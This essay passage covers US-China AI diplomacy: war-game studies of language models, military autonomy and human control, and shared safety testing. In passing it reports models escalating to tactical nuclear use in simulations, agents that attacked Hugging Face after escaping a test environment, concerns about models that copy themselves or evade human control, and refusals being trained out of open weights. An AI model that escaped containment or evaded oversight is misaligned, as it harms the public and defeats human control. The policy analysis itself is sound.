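Several research groups have tested how language models behave when put in charge of imaginary countries. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries over 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up arms. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

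*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, describes a newer test with more capable models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, although all-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline, which is worrying for decisions like how to respond to the missile warning.

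These figures do not predict what an AI adviser would do in a real crisis, because the researchers offered nuclear weapons as a move and the models had nothing to lose. Human players escalate in war games too, so it is more informative to compare models with people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices depended heavily on the instructions. Yet the models' decisions hardly changed when the researchers told them to imitate pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths".

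In a 2025 benchmark of foreign policy decisions, the Center for Strategic and International Studies found that Alibaba's Qwen2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 recommended escalation more readily than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two commanders using different models could therefore receive different advice about the same event. The studies justify careful testing of any model that advises commanders. They provide less evidence on whether humans would catch its mistakes. Liao told VOA that analysts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

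### Why both militaries want speed

Liao also said that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an adversary does. Chinese military writers have discussed this for years. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) described PLA thinkers who expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow. For *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), Emelia Probasco, Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul of Georgetown University studied thousands of PLA procurement requests from 2023 and 2024 and found demand for AI that would speed up decisions and targeting. These requests show what the PLA wants, but the systems that actually work may fall far short of that.

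Other Chinese writing is more cautious. Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) found that Chinese defence experts were worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that officers cannot trust. The Communist Party has its own reason to keep important decisions away from machines, since it insists on firm control of the army.

The Pentagon is moving in the same direction as the PLA. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a plan to prepare the command by October 2027, while the army speeds up work on autonomous artillery and combat vehicles. On 2 December, less than two weeks after Bessent described the understanding with China, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term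 deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported new deadlines for the project. The plans do not contradict Bessent's third version, since a person could launch an operation that autonomous weapons then carried out.

### Giving the words some content

Confidence-building measures could bring military practice closer to the principle of human control without either side revealing its software. The first step would be to agree on definitions. Officers from both countries could take ten cases, such as a missile warning, a drone blockade and a cyberattack on a radar, and state whether each is a major action and who must approve it. Identifying where they disagree would be more useful than another presidential statement.

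The two militaries could then brief each other on doctrine. The Pentagon could explain how it applies Directive 3000.09, and the PLA could explain which commanders may authorise an autonomous weapon and how they can recall it. These briefings would give each side a baseline for noticing later changes in training or organisation, though they would not prove that either military follows its rules in wartime.

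The two militaries could also notify each other before large tests of autonomous weapons, so that neither mistakes a drone swarm exercise for the start of an attack. China told the United States in advance about an intercontinental missile test over the Pacific in September 2024, and the Pentagon welcomed the warning. A notice could give the place, dates and type of craft without revealing how the craft work.

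Encounters involving uncrewed craft need separate rules. In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it five days later. Nobody was on board, which probably made the seizure less risky to attempt and easier to resolve. If an armed drone defended itself automatically, the same act could lead to an exchange of fire. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War rules for ships at sea. The agreement could set minimum distances, require signals that identify a craft as autonomous, and forbid automatic fire in response to a close approach. These rules are unusually easy to check because both navies can observe how a drone behaves even if they cannot see its code. Xiao also wants a dedicated channel for managing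 the risks of uncrewed platforms.

The objection to keeping humans in control is that each side gains by moving faster. If an American commander takes two minutes to approve a strike and a Chinese system takes two seconds, the United States may lose its launchers, ships or aircraft before the commander decides how to use them. Fearing that outcome, each military may remove human approval before the other does, which is a security dilemma.

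The objection is strong for interception, jamming and combat between drones, where survival depends on reacting within seconds, and a ban on automation there would probably fail. It is much weaker for the decision to attack the other country's territory. Forces that can survive a first strike do not need to respond within two minutes, so mobile launchers, dispersed aircraft and backup communications can give people time to decide. Each government can pay for these without the other's consent, though they cost far more than a promise to keep humans in control.

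## Shared testing, standards and safety research

Besides human control of weapons, Bessent expected the two governments to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing seems a natural subject for cooperation, since neither country wants its AI to fail. But a laboratory that explains how it found that a model can break into power stations also explains how to get a model to do it. Governments therefore have to separate safety knowledge that makes a rival safer from knowledge that makes it stronger or exposes their own secrets.

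### Sorting safety research by what it gives away

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider four ways cooperation could backfire. It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones. It could help the rival more than oneself. It could reveal secrets about other technology, such as the weak points of a power grid. Or it could give a hostile partner a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in jointly written software. They then check four areas of research for these dangers.

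| Area | What the two sides would share | Main danger | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods of checking agreements | Ways to confirm a claim about a model or data centre | Inspectors learn about hardware and security, or a partner hides a backdoor in the tool | Check only narrow claims, and develop the tools in public |
| Protocols and standards | Written procedures, such as how to report an incident | A country pushes rules that favour its own companies | Write down only what both sides already know |
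| Infrastructure | Testing software or a shared computing cluster | A partner uses it for harmful work or tampers with it | Prefer testing software to computing power |
| Evaluations | Test questions, testing methods and joint tests | Methods that improve a test can also improve a model | Begin with harmless subjects, such as false or biased answers |

Bucknall and colleagues judge the first two areas easier for rivals to cooperate on than the last two, though they do not advise against any of them. Evaluations are harder partly because a good tester tries to bring out everything a model can do. Researchers found some years ago, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. A tester who knows such a technique should use it, because a test that underestimates a model is of little use for safety, but sharing the technique with a rival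 improves the rival's model. A country developing an AI system to attack networks could also use a shared cyber test to measure its progress.

The ranking is a useful start, but its areas are broad. A test of whether models invent facts is easier to share than a standard for protecting model weights that is detailed enough to be useful. Bucknall and colleagues also rely on expert judgement and assess only the dangers of cooperation, leaving its benefits to later work. Protocols are safe to share largely because they contain nothing new to either side. They make results comparable, which is useful only if the two countries then compare their results.

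Universities typically check foreign partners against sanctions lists and research topics against export control lists. These checks can stop a professor from working with a military laboratory, but they rarely address what a particular piece of AI safety research would reveal.

### When safety research also improves capability

Some safety techniques also make models more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones those people prefer. Developers use RLHF to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes models better at following instructions. An American official could reasonably worry that sharing the next such technique would help China catch up.

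In the worked example of the race, the United States can gain from sharing a safety technique even if it also helps China compete. When both countries race and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, each expects a payoff of 2.4. Suppose the United States shares a technique that lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8% but raises China's chance of winning by *y*. The American payoff becomes 0.92(6 − 8*y*) − 2.4, which is more than 2.4 as long as *y* is below about ten percentage points, up from a starting chance of 50%. If Washington also minds China gaining more than it does, with the sensitivity *k* = 1 used earlier, the limit drops to about three points. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a small boost to a rival can be worth accepting when an accident in either country would harm both.

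Safety research can also weaken the case for restraint. In the earlier table, a 15% risk from one racer and 20% from two gave each country a reason to be careful as long as the other was. A technique that cut these risks to 5% and 10% would turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries that had been careful together, with payoffs of 6 each, might then both race and get 2.4 each. If they were already racing, the same technique would raise each country's payoff from −1.2 to 2.4. The two countries are now closer to racing than to mutual care, so the possible loss of restraint is a weak reason to withhold safety techniques today. It would be a stronger reason if the two governments agreed to slow down.

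Washington and Beijing could begin by sharing techniques that add little capability or that researchers have already published. Containment is a good candidate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so after escaping from a closed test environment, and a general description of how to isolate one doesn't make any model more capable. A company would still want to keep the details of its own defences private.

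### Locks on nuclear weapons, and laboratories that worked together

The United States made a similar choice about permissive action links, which are coded locks inside nuclear weapons that prevent anyone without the right code from arming them. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962, partly because he worried about who could get access to weapons stored on allied bases. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. John McNaughton, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, also described the locks in a public speech in December 1962.

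Washington shared the idea of coded locks for nuclear weapons with Moscow because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed Americans. The early locks were simple enough to explain without describing the weapons around them, so Washington could keep its codes and weapon designs secret. Later locks were more complicated and more closely tied to how the warhead worked. When China sought help with such locks in the 1990s, Washington reportedly refused because it feared revealing too much. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), which compares several of these cases, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that complex safety technology is harder to transfer because experts have to work together closely, which requires more trust.

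American and Russian weapons laboratories did that closer work after the Cold War. Their directors visited each other's sites in February 1992, and their scientists soon ran joint experiments in basic physics, including work on extremely strong magnetic fields. From 1994 they also improved the protection of Russian nuclear material, with better barriers, sensors and record-keeping. They kept warhead designs out of the work. The physics experiments let the scientists get to know one another before they began the protection work, which required visits to secret sites.

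A smaller American programme with Chinese nuclear laboratories began in the mid-1990s. In 1998 the two sides demonstrated equipment in Beijing for guarding nuclear material. The exchanges stopped soon afterward, when a US congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. A spying scandal could make a joint AI project politically impossible in the same way, even if the project was not the source of the leak.

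The comparison with AI is also imperfect because developers often build safety into a model through the same training that makes it useful, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. Containment and weight security are closer to the locks. Better security at a Chinese laboratory would benefit Americans by helping to keep a dangerous model away from criminals, but it would also make the laboratory harder for American intelligence to penetrate. To help with security, the US government would have to value that protection more than the intelligence access it would lose.

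### What American and Chinese documents have in common

Two governments can write a common test only if they worry about some of the same failures. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for shared worries in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They collected the texts in April 2024 from a policy database, a report on AI safety in China, and companies' publications. Most were from 2023 or later. They left out declarations aimed at foreign audiences because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people.

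Researchers read the documents in their original languages and marked every passage about a risk or a way of governing AI, which produced 430 quotations. Two authors then independently rated how far the two countries agreed on each subject and settled their differences by discussion. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material agreed, and "moderate" meant partial agreement with important differences.

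| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety, consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Bias, opaque models, failure in unusual conditions, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Testing, simulated attacks on models, outside audits, registration, labels on AI-made content |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, legal liability, limits on inputs, trial schemes |

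The differences over dangerous capabilities matter most for joint testing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, tested models on hazardous chemicals but classed the topic as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. The question in American documents was how much a model would help someone build a weapon compared with what that person could already find on the internet.

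A model could pass a Chinese-style content test and fail an American-style capability test. One that refuses every question about nerve agents would get a perfect score on the content test. But if its weights are open, a user can train the refusals away, and the model may then be very capable of helping someone poison people. The capability test would detect this, provided the testers removed the safeguards first. Conversely, a model with no useful knowledge of chemistry could fail the content test by answering badly instead of refusing.

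Siddiqui and colleagues found signs of convergence between the two countries. A Chinese standards committee, TC260, mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 safety standard, though it dropped the reference from a later draft. Documents from both countries discussed malware and the theft of model weights. Both also raised concerns about models that copy themselves or evade human control, though these were much more common in the American documents.

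The study's American evidence is now weaker than its Chinese evidence. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from an order by President Biden that Trump has since rescinded. The study also includes only three American company documents, compared with 13 Chinese ones. It did not calculate how consistently different researchers would have marked the same passage. The study is better evidence that the two bureaucracies can understand each other's vocabulary than of what either government would accept today.

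### Joint testing, one step at a time

A joint testing arrangement could start with agreeing on definitions and leave access to the other side's models until last, so that each government can stop if the drawbacks of the exchange begin to outweigh the benefits.

Beijing seems interested in the definitions. According to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, the dialogue's first practical task was to agree on how to classify and grade AI risks. The two sides would decide what counts as a major risk and which behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. A workable definition has to name something testers can measure. For biological weapons, the two sides could call a model's help dangerous if people with basic training complete a harmless stand-in task significantly more often with the model than with an ordinary internet search.

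The two sides could then build common test sets, beginning with reliability and resistance to manipulation. They could publish some questions as examples and keep the rest sealed, so that developers cannot train their models on the answers. To find out whether their procedures match, both could first test the same open-weight model, which requires no access to anyone's secrets. If each side drew 200 questions at random from a large shared pool, and the model answered about 60% correctly, their results could easily differ by up to ten percentage points by chance. A gap of 20 points would mean they were running the test differently.

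Friendly governments have already done some shared testing. Bucknall and colleagues describe a pilot exercise in which an international network of AI safety institutes used the British testing software Inspect and a Singaporean counterpart, Moonshot. China could use the same kind of software, because the general framework doesn't contain the sensitive questions a government might run on it.

After that, each country would test its own unreleased models and share the results with the other. It could send full scores for ordinary reliability tests. When testing whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, it might report only whether the model had crossed an agreed threshold and whether its developer had added safeguards before release, because a rival could use exact scores to identify the model most worth stealing.

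Self-testing leaves room for cheating or weak effort. The other side could catch some of this by repeating the test once the model is public. Suppose a government reports that a model completed 10% of 200 cyber tasks, and its rival later gets 25%. The difference is about four times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The rival may have used a better method, but the two sides would have a specific discrepancy to discuss. This check would miss any model that a company keeps for internal use.

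Access to the other side's unreleased models would come last, if at all. In 2024 the American and British safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release, but their countries are close allies. Between rivals, testing could enable distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. The US government already accuses Chinese developers of this, and a tester who sends a model thousands of difficult questions and stores the replies is collecting the same material. Access between the United States and China is also unequal. CAISI can download and test DeepSeek's models without asking anyone, while Chinese testers have no such access to the best American models. In June 2026 Washington briefly suspended foreign citizens' use of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, according to World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*.

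Bessent's proposal is much more modest than any of this. Officials could exchange best practices by describing how they already test models, without first agreeing on definitions. Bucknall and colleagues would call that coordination, in which the parties pursue a common goal separately, rather than collaboration, in which they work on it together. The proposal has broadened since May, when Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Bessent wanted a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models away from criminals and other non-state groups. By November he was talking more generally about testing models before release.

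It is unclear whether the exchange has begun. In his television interview of 20 November, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times. Four days later, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, since an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. China already requires security assessments of public chatbots, but American developers mostly test voluntarily, which makes it harder for Washington to promise any particular test.

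CAISI and its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), are the obvious American participants. China has several candidates. TC260 writes technical standards, CAICT runs safety benchmarks, and the Cyberspace Administration has the regulatory power. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory researches frontier risks, and the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese institutions, has presented itself abroad since 2025 as a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. An American proposal could easily end up at an organisation that understands the tests but can't commit the government. Beijing could prevent this by naming one lead body and giving it authority to call on the others.

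### What unofficial dialogues have produced

Much of the preparatory work has taken place in Track 2 talks. The longest-running series on AI and security brings together Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution. The center counts 14 rounds since October 2019, as well as three reports on terminology. The terminology work matters because translation causes real trouble in this field. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese official who proposes cooperation on AI *anquan* could mean preventing accidents, defending networks or controlling political content.

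The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. In their first statement, issued at Ditchley in England in 2023, they called for coordinated action on AI risks. In Beijing the following year, they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or deceiving regulators. In Venice later that year, they recommended research on ways to check compliance with agreements.

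The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came from a larger conference, with participants from leading American AI companies and Chinese universities. It divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. It also considers which work competitors would share out of self-interest, the same question that Bucknall and colleagues address.

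The influence of these talks on policy is hard to trace. Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on nuclear weapons dealt with a danger that experts from both countries had discussed for years, but the two governments had reasons of their own to make it. The agenda of the new dialogue offers somewhat better evidence. In the Tsinghua CISS collection of June 2026, which draws on the Brookings talks, the centre's deputy director, Xiao Qian, suggested joint discussions of evaluation and safety testing, and Sun proposed shared categories of risk. By autumn, Bessent was promoting the joint discussions, and the state broadcaster's commentary account was promoting the shared categories after conversations with leading Track 2 participants. Officials may have reached the same ideas independently, since both are fairly obvious places to begin.

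The experts in these meetings also choose to attend them, so they may agree more than their governments do. Siddiqui, a lead author of both the research-sorting paper and the document study, works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues. So he knows unusually well what Chinese and American scientists are willing to discuss, but he also has a stake in finding common ground. Kyle Chan of Brookings, which has hosted such talks since 2019, told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve discussions, but that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

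## Joint work for public benefit

Governments can steer technology without bans by choosing which research to fund, which products to buy, which data to release, whether publicly funded scientists must publish their results, and what help to give poorer countries. Solar power shows how much such choices can achieve. *Differential Technology Development* credits its success to persistent investment while the electricity was still too expensive to compete. Panel prices have fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total shipped, so ten doublings cut the price to about 11% of its starting level.

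The United States and China can each support useful technology without the other's consent, so a joint programme is worth the effort only if it adds something, such as data that only the other country can collect.

### Protective technologies first

Differential technological development means advancing the technologies that reduce a danger before the ones that create it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024) applies it to whole portfolios of research. A protective technology may make a dangerous one safer, as carbon capture does for a coal plant. It may also limit the damage without changing the dangerous technology, as a vaccine does, or replace that technology, as solar power can replace coal.

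Sandberg suspects that someone will eventually build any important technology that is possible. Bans have worked when the equipment is large and visible or when few people want the product, as with human cloning. They tend to fail when small groups can do the work cheaply and out of sight. But even if a dangerous technology will be built anyway, governments can influence which defences are ready by then.

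AI tools could help a small group design a dangerous virus. One defence is for laboratories to detect outbreaks early by reading the genetic material in sewage and looking for unfamiliar sequences that are becoming more common. If infections double every five days, an outbreak detected 20 days sooner is one-sixteenth the size.

Suppose the design tools would spread at the start of 2030, and a worldwide detection network would be ready four years later. Suppose also that the tools create a 2% chance of a catastrophic outbreak each year without the network and a 0.5% chance with it. All these numbers are invented.

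| Plan | Chance of a catastrophe, 2030 to 2033 |
|---|---|
| No change | 7.8% |
| Network ready three years sooner | 3.5% |
| Design tools delayed by three years | 2.0% |
| Both | 0.5% |

Delay appears to do more good than faster detection, but it works only if every capable laboratory complies. If ten laboratories could build the tools, and each had a 10% chance of going ahead anyway, all ten would hold back only 35% of the time. The average risk under the delay would then be 5.8%, higher than under faster detection. Sandberg argues more generally that one mistaken actor can defeat a ban, whereas one determined funder may be enough to produce a protective technology. The United States and China could therefore start on the detection network without waiting for a worldwide agreement on design tools. Each would also benefit from sensors in the other country, because the network would otherwise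 miss outbreaks that start there.

Joint work on protective technology depends on being able to separate it from dangerous technology. The mathematician John von Neumann doubted this was possible in a 1955 essay quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). He thought technologies were so intertwined that stopping the harmful ones would require ending all technological progress. He added that efforts to keep military science separate from open science succeed for perhaps five years.

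Preventing the misuse of DNA synthesis illustrates his worry. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against a list of known pathogens, but this will miss new designs, so Sandberg wants better screening methods. But a model that could detect danger in an unfamiliar sequence might also help someone search for dangerous sequences. Sewage monitoring carries less of this risk because it mostly detects pathogens that are already spreading. It also meets two of Sandberg's conditions for success, because it acts directly on the danger and people can agree on whether it works by counting the days from first infection to alarm.

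### The Science and Technology Agreement

President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed the US-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement in January 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. The agreement provides a legal framework for joint research by the two governments but does not require any particular project. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) counts about 30 protocols between agencies and 40 narrower agreements under the 1979 agreement, on subjects from agriculture to nuclear fusion.

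In the 1990s, American and Chinese researchers followed about 250,000 women in China to test whether folic acid pills, taken around the time of conception, prevented severe defects of the brain and spine in their babies. The pills cut the risk by about 80% in a northern region where the defects were common, and by about 40% in the south, where they were rarer. The study needed a very large population with a high rate of defects, which China had, and its results apply to pregnant women everywhere.

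The agreement lapsed in August 2024, and the two governments revived it that December for five years, with a narrower scope. A State Department official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) that the renewed version was limited to basic research of mutual benefit, such as work with earthquake sensor data. According to Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine, the remaining fields include climate, oceanography, geology, and the collection of flu and air quality data, while the exclusions include AI, semiconductors and quantum computing. The South China Morning Post reports that the new terms also strengthen provisions on researchers' safety, dispute settlement and reciprocal access to data.

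McKenzie (2024), in *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*, reported that the two governments had not published the agreement's text, so its exact scope is uncertain. It probably covers exchanging flu data for the joint disease-forecasting system that Sun proposes, but probably not jointly building the AI model that would make the forecasts.

### The Clean Energy Research Center

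The Clean Energy Research Center was more ambitious because it was supposed to develop technology that companies could sell. Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao announced it in November 2009. It was to receive at least $150 million of public and private money over five years, split evenly between the two countries, according to a fact sheet published by the USC US-China Institute (2009). The work covered cleaner coal, cleaner vehicles and energy-efficient buildings. In November 2014 Obama and Xi extended the programme to 2020 with up to $150 million more, as Breaking Energy (2015) reported.

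Each government paid its own researchers. Participants kept the rights to inventions and know-how from outside the joint project. Both governments endorsed a Technology Management Plan for each field, which specified who would own new inventions and obliged partners to negotiate in good faith over non-exclusive licences for inventions they made together. One American participant relied on the plan when a Chinese company demanded an exclusive licence. The two sides settled on a non-exclusive one, which left the American side free to license the technology to other Chinese companies.

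The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reviewed the programme in *U.S.-China Cooperation* (2016). By then, the US Department of Energy had committed $47.5 million to the programme. By the end of 2015 it had supported 1,124 researchers in the two countries, who filed 26 patent applications and launched 15 products, including software that saves energy in buildings. The auditors could not tell whether this was a good return because the department had never set targets.

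The two sides also collaborated less than the term "joint research" suggests. American participants shared background intellectual property with Chinese organisations in only three of more than 80 projects. The companies told the auditors that they were wary of sharing it with any potential competitor, and some distrusted Chinese courts. *Managing intellectual property rights in cross-border clean energy collaboration* (Lewis, 2014) found that the programme generated new inventions but that very few came from Americans and Chinese working together.

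Exchanging measurements went better. Some American and Chinese organisations in the vehicle programme shared their battery test results, which saved months of charging and discharging batteries. Coal researchers used data from a Chinese power plant to model carbon capture at an American one, and found that capture could cost much less than they had first estimated. Companies risk little by sharing such data, because a competitor can learn how long a battery lasts without learning how to make it.

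The World Resources Institute's *U.S.-China Clean Energy Collaboration* credits the centre with building trust and recommends that its coal programme do more demonstration projects. But the closer a technology gets to market, the more its owner has to lose by sharing it. A joint AI project would be easier to sustain if it pooled disease counts or weather records than if it required companies to share their models.

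### Climate and health agreements

The climate agreements did not require the two countries to share technology. In November 2014 Obama and Xi jointly announced national targets. The United States would cut greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below 2005 levels by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. The announcement gave other governments a reason to take the Paris negotiations seriously, because the two countries produced roughly 40% of the world's carbon dioxide. More than 190 countries adopted the Paris Agreement a year later.

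President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. President Biden rejoined it, but Beijing suspended bilateral climate talks in August 2022 over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In the Sunnylands statement of November 2023, the two governments supported tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030 and said that their next climate targets would cover all greenhouse gases, including methane. In January 2025 Trump again ordered a withdrawal from Paris. That September Xi announced a 2035 target covering all greenhouse gases, so China kept this part of the arrangement after Washington had abandoned it. China could do so because the target also suited its own plans, which include selling clean energy equipment.

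Health cooperation depended on having American staff in China. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) expanded its work in China, and the two countries tracked flu together. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the CDC's staff in China had fallen from about 47 to 14 since January 2017. The agency had ended the post of an American epidemiologist inside China's disease control centre in July 2019, months before Covid-19 appeared. The CDC denied that these cuts had delayed news of the outbreak.

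China also withdrew from joint work. The Congressional Research Service reports that China cut off access to American-funded coronavirus work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in 2019, and that it had reportedly withheld flu strains needed for American vaccines. More American staff might have heard rumours sooner, but they could not have made Chinese officials release samples. A joint detection network would need a rule to prevent withholding, such as automatic release of results from agreed sites before any official in either capital can block it.

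### What the loss of scientific ties has cost

In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Inside Higher Ed reported that the department charged about a dozen university researchers, typically with hiding Chinese affiliations or funding on grant applications. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most publicly funded medical research in the US, also investigated scientists' foreign ties. The Justice Department ended the initiative in 2022.

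Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of American policy on researchers in China. They compared how citations changed after 2018 for scientists who had previously worked with Americans and for those who had worked with Europeans. The difference between these changes is the effect of the policy if the two groups' citations would otherwise have changed in the same way. They found that scientists with American ties lost 6% of their yearly citations. The loss was greater for highly productive scientists in fields that the United States dominates.

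This comparison cannot separate the effect of the China Initiative from that of the other restrictions that began in 2018. Citations measure attention as well as quality, so part of the fall may have happened only because Americans stopped citing former partners.

American scientists lost out too. *The impact of US-China tensions on US science*, a study led by the economist Ruixue Jia, used publication records of more than 113,000 scientists in the United States to compare those who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. The first group's impact, measured by citations, fell by 10%, according to Setopati, a Nepalese news site. China's long border closure during the pandemic could explain part of the fall. But the decline was steepest in fields that had received more NIH money and worked more with China, which suggests the investigations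 contributed.

Interviews support this explanation. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?* reports that some scientists who were not under investigation felt they had to choose between American grants and Chinese partners, and often changed their research topics. Even so, in 2021 Americans wrote more papers with scientists in China than with those in any other country. These studies measure the policy's harms, but none estimates how much theft the investigations prevented.

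Several legal barriers remain. Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment, which Congress renews in annual spending laws, has stopped NASA from using its funds for bilateral work with China unless it certifies to Congress that the work poses no risk of transferring sensitive technology. NASA used this exception in 2023 so that scientists it funds could apply to study Moon rocks from China's Chang'e-5 mission. In 2025 the NIH barred institutions in China from its restricted databases of human health and genetic information. China also has strict rules on sending human genetic data abroad. A joint disease project would have to satisfy both governments if it relied on patients' genomes, which can identify people in a way that sewage samples do not.

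In July 2026 the Pentagon expanded its list of foreign institutions engaged in "problematic activities" to 130, 88 of them Chinese. China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026) reports that the additions included Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, two of China's leading general universities. The Pentagon said it wanted to stop unauthorised technology transfers. China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of having "politicized, weaponized and instrumentalized" research cooperation. The list gives American universities a reason to avoid partners that a health or climate project might need, though it does not ban all joint work.

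### Benefits for other countries

The two governments have supported each other's proposals for helping the rest of the world use AI. In March 2024 the United States led a UN General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and China was one of more than 120 co-sponsors. In July China led a resolution on helping developing countries build the skills and infrastructure to use AI, and the United States was one of more than 140 co-sponsors. Both passed without a vote. The American text stressed human rights, while the Chinese one called for a "non-discriminatory business environment", an indirect criticism of American export controls. Neither resolution is binding or provides funding, so each government gave up little by supporting the other's text.

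A commentary published by ICAS, a research institute in Washington, proposes that the two countries start with education and medical research in developing countries, where their interests conflict less than in security. But their main initiatives since then have been separate. In July 2025, China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create a programme to export complete packages of American AI, from chips and data systems to models and applications for uses such as health and farming. Federal lenders can help finance the packages.

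This rivalry can help buyers. A health ministry with an American and a Chinese offer can bargain over price, training and control of its data, or use one of China's many open-weight models. But rivals may also damage each other's useful work. During the pandemic, both countries supplied poorer ones with vaccines. Reuters revealed in 2024 that the American military had secretly used fake social media accounts to discredit Chinese vaccines in the Philippines. Chinese state media cast doubt on the safety of Western vaccines. If people refused either country's vaccines as a result, public health suffered.

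Separate systems can also lead to incompatible standards. For third-generation mobile phones, China developed its own network standard alongside the European and American ones, and many handsets worked on only some of the networks. AI models are easier to replace than chips, because many models accept requests in the same format, while programs written for Nvidia's chips often need substantial changes to run well on Huawei's. A country that accepts a complete package may therefore find it expensive to switch later.

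The two governments could reduce this cost by agreeing on common formats for health records, crop data and weather data, which would let a country keep its data when it changes supplier. As a precedent, the GAO reports that an American trade agency helped China develop electricity grid standards to match those in the United States. The agency wanted to increase American exports, so common standards can appeal even to a government mainly interested in sales. Suppliers that profit from locking in their customers have less reason to support them.

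### Disputes over what is beneficial

A civilian project can unintentionally help a rival's armed forces. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied how surfaces reflect radar waves. Sandberg recounts that Soviet censors saw no military reason to suppress his book, and American engineers translated it and used it in their work on stealth bombers. When American officials restrict work with Chinese universities, they worry that it could help China's military in the same way. Beijing replies that Washington defines national security so broadly that it covers ordinary science. Both positions have some force, because almost any research on sensors, materials or AI could have a military use, but banning all of it would also end joint work on floods and crop disease. As with AI safety research, what a project would reveal is a better guide to its risk than which university is involved.

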